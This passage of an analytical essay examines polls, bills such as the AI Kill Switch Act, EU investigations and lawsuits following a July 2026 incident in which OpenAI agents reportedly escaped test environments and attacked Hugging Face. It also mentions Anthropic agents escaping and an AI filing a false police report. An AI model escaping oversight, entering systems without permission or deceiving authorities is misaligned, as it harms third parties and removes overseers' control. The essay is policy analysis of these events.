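Perhaps people were thinking instead about jobs and data centres, which were already major worries. In May, 79 per cent of respondents told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reported that in June half of Americans feared AI could cost someone in their household a job. People can evidently change their minds quickly about something that may be built near their homes. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to local data centres grew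 by 12 points in four months, while answers about AI's overall impact hardly changed.

Alongside these worries, people were still concerned about loss of control. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said, "People relate to that." In October, more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems than of AI eliminating many jobs. The July incident may have contributed to that, but ABC News gives no earlier figure for comparison.

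Jobs and data centres may matter mainly because of what the repeated questions measure. Quinnipiac asks about harm in people's "day-to-day lives". An attack on a website for software developers could alarm someone about the future of AI without changing their answer, because it didn't affect their work, bills or children's school. Asking people in June and again in August whether companies can control their models would have been a much better test.

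### The crowded weeks before the September polls

Even a large rise in September would have been hard to credit to the July incident, because so much else had happened:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development of advanced AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of people had followed news of such calls.
- An Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that the technology could threaten humanity.
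- President Trump dismissed the warnings, which may have influenced his supporters. Even so, 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 70 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris.
- Candidates in the November midterm elections were arguing about data centres.
- More attacks by OpenAI's models came to light.

The executives' calls are the most serious complication, because they concerned the same danger and reached most of the public. If the July incident prompted the calls, any change in opinion they caused was partly an indirect effect of the incident. If the executives would have spoken out anyway, the calls are a rival explanation for the change. Polls from late July and August, before the calls, would separate the effects of the incident and the calls better than any from September.

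### Bills, promises and investigations

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes this as a power for certain emergencies.

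The press release opens with these powers, not the incident. A journalist, Baeza Garcia (2026), connected the bill to the incident in the headline *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Lieu used the incident later, when he wrote that the agents had "selected a leader". Two days is very little time to draft a bill and find a sponsor in the other party, so the two men had probably prepared it earlier. That would fit John Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which advocates keep proposals ready until an event brings them attention.

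A kill switch also suits the films better than the incident. HAL and Skynet are dangerous because they resist being switched off. OpenAI was able to stop its tests and deactivate the main model, but took days to notice what the agents were doing. A rule requiring companies to monitor such tests would have addressed that failure more directly.

The White House chose voluntary commitments. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", but on 29 September he met the heads of leading technology companies and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News. ABC's report links the meeting to the industry's warnings and does not mention Hugging Face. In December 2026 Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures would address the kind of poor supervision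 OpenAI had admitted to, but they do not show that the administration was responding to the July attack.

Members of Congress proposed tougher measures during the autumn. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, compares three of them: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Hugging Face was such a third party in the July incident, but this does not show that the incident prompted the provision.

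The connection is easier to see in Greg Casar's case, because his letter criticising OpenAI over the attack shows that he was following the incident closely. In September he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, as Reason reported in November 2026. Such a ban goes far beyond what the incident alone could justify.

European officials have a more direct reason to act, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The Commission may struggle to show that its law applies, since The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue a research exemption covers such tests.

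The lack of a new American law after four and a half months does not show that the incident failed as a focusing event. Congress took about thirteen months to reform FEMA after Katrina and nearly two years to pass the Dodd-Frank Act after Lehman Brothers failed. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026 while stressing the need to regulate AI. If Congress now passes a law, historians will have to separate the effect of the July attack from that of the election.

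### Whose fault is a foreseeable attack?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

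Bonta also objects to how people have told the story. He says news reports and OpenAI's own statements evoked "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok", when the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The distinction matters to his case because OpenAI looks unlucky if the model's behavior was unexpected, but negligent if it knew the model was dangerous and tested it in a flawed environment. Critics such as Eryk Salvaggio had already made this argument in essays, but Bonta is asking a court to impose penalties based on it.

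His account needs to be checked. For example, he writes that OpenAI claims to have learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, but the company said in July that its own security team had found the activity. Hindsight could also make the incident seem more foreseeable than it was, so the best evidence would be documents from before 9 July, such as OpenAI's records of the related activity its staff saw in May.

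### Company leaders' warnings as evidence

On 12 November four nonprofit groups filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July incident, in which "hundreds" of agents escaped and attacked another company's platform. It then lists other cases, including a false report that an AI model submitted to the Philadelphia police.

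The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new advanced models. They rely on a California law against unfair competition, which covers business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI systems that improve themselves. According to Swenson, they argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers. They also say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with these threats, which matters because private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property.

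The plaintiffs quote the executives' own warnings to support their case. Swenson cites two public statements by AI leaders. Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, and Musk said that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Courts generally allow a party's own words as evidence against it. Lawyers can use such statements to show that a company knew about a danger, since it can hardly claim that nobody foresaw what its chief executive described on television. They can also use them to show that the danger is serious, because a warning is more persuasive from someone who profits from the product than from a campaigner who wants to ban it.

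Amodei and Altman are in the reverse of the usual position of people who warn of a disaster, because they run the companies they are warning about. Their record of warnings might vindicate them as forecasters, but it could also make them liable as manufacturers. Brooksley Born, by contrast, gained credibility from her testimony because other officials had refused to act on it. TEPCO's executives were in a position similar to Amodei and Altman's after Fukushima, when shareholders used the company's own tsunami calculation against them, although TEPCO had made that calculation privately.

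However, the warnings are not enough to prove the plaintiffs' case. An estimated 1 in 4 chance of a bad future is an opinion about where the technology is heading, and it does not identify an unlawful act by Anthropic. Musk made his remark in 2023, before the models in the July incident existed. Executives have also spoken of AI's dangers while arguing for regulation or describing their safety work, so a judge could read their warnings as a sign of responsibility. The hacking incidents are stronger evidence for part of the case, because they involve identifiable victims and systems that the models had no permission to enter. But proof that a company supervised its tests badly would better support an order to supervise them properly than a halt to all new models.

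The companies could reply that their leaders were only speculating. Calling the warnings marketing would be much more awkward, because they would be admitting that they had frightened the public to sell a product and confirming what 26 per cent of Americans in *Politico*'s poll already suspected. When Bot Mutiny described the case on 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

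Acting on the warnings also carries a legal risk. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", or slow down together. The users say the agreement illegally restrains competition. A company that fears the danger can therefore be sued whether it continues or agrees with its rivals to slow down. Its lawyers may well advise its executives to say less about the danger in public. Regulators could reduce the temptation to stay quiet by requiring companies to report known risks and penalizing those that don't.
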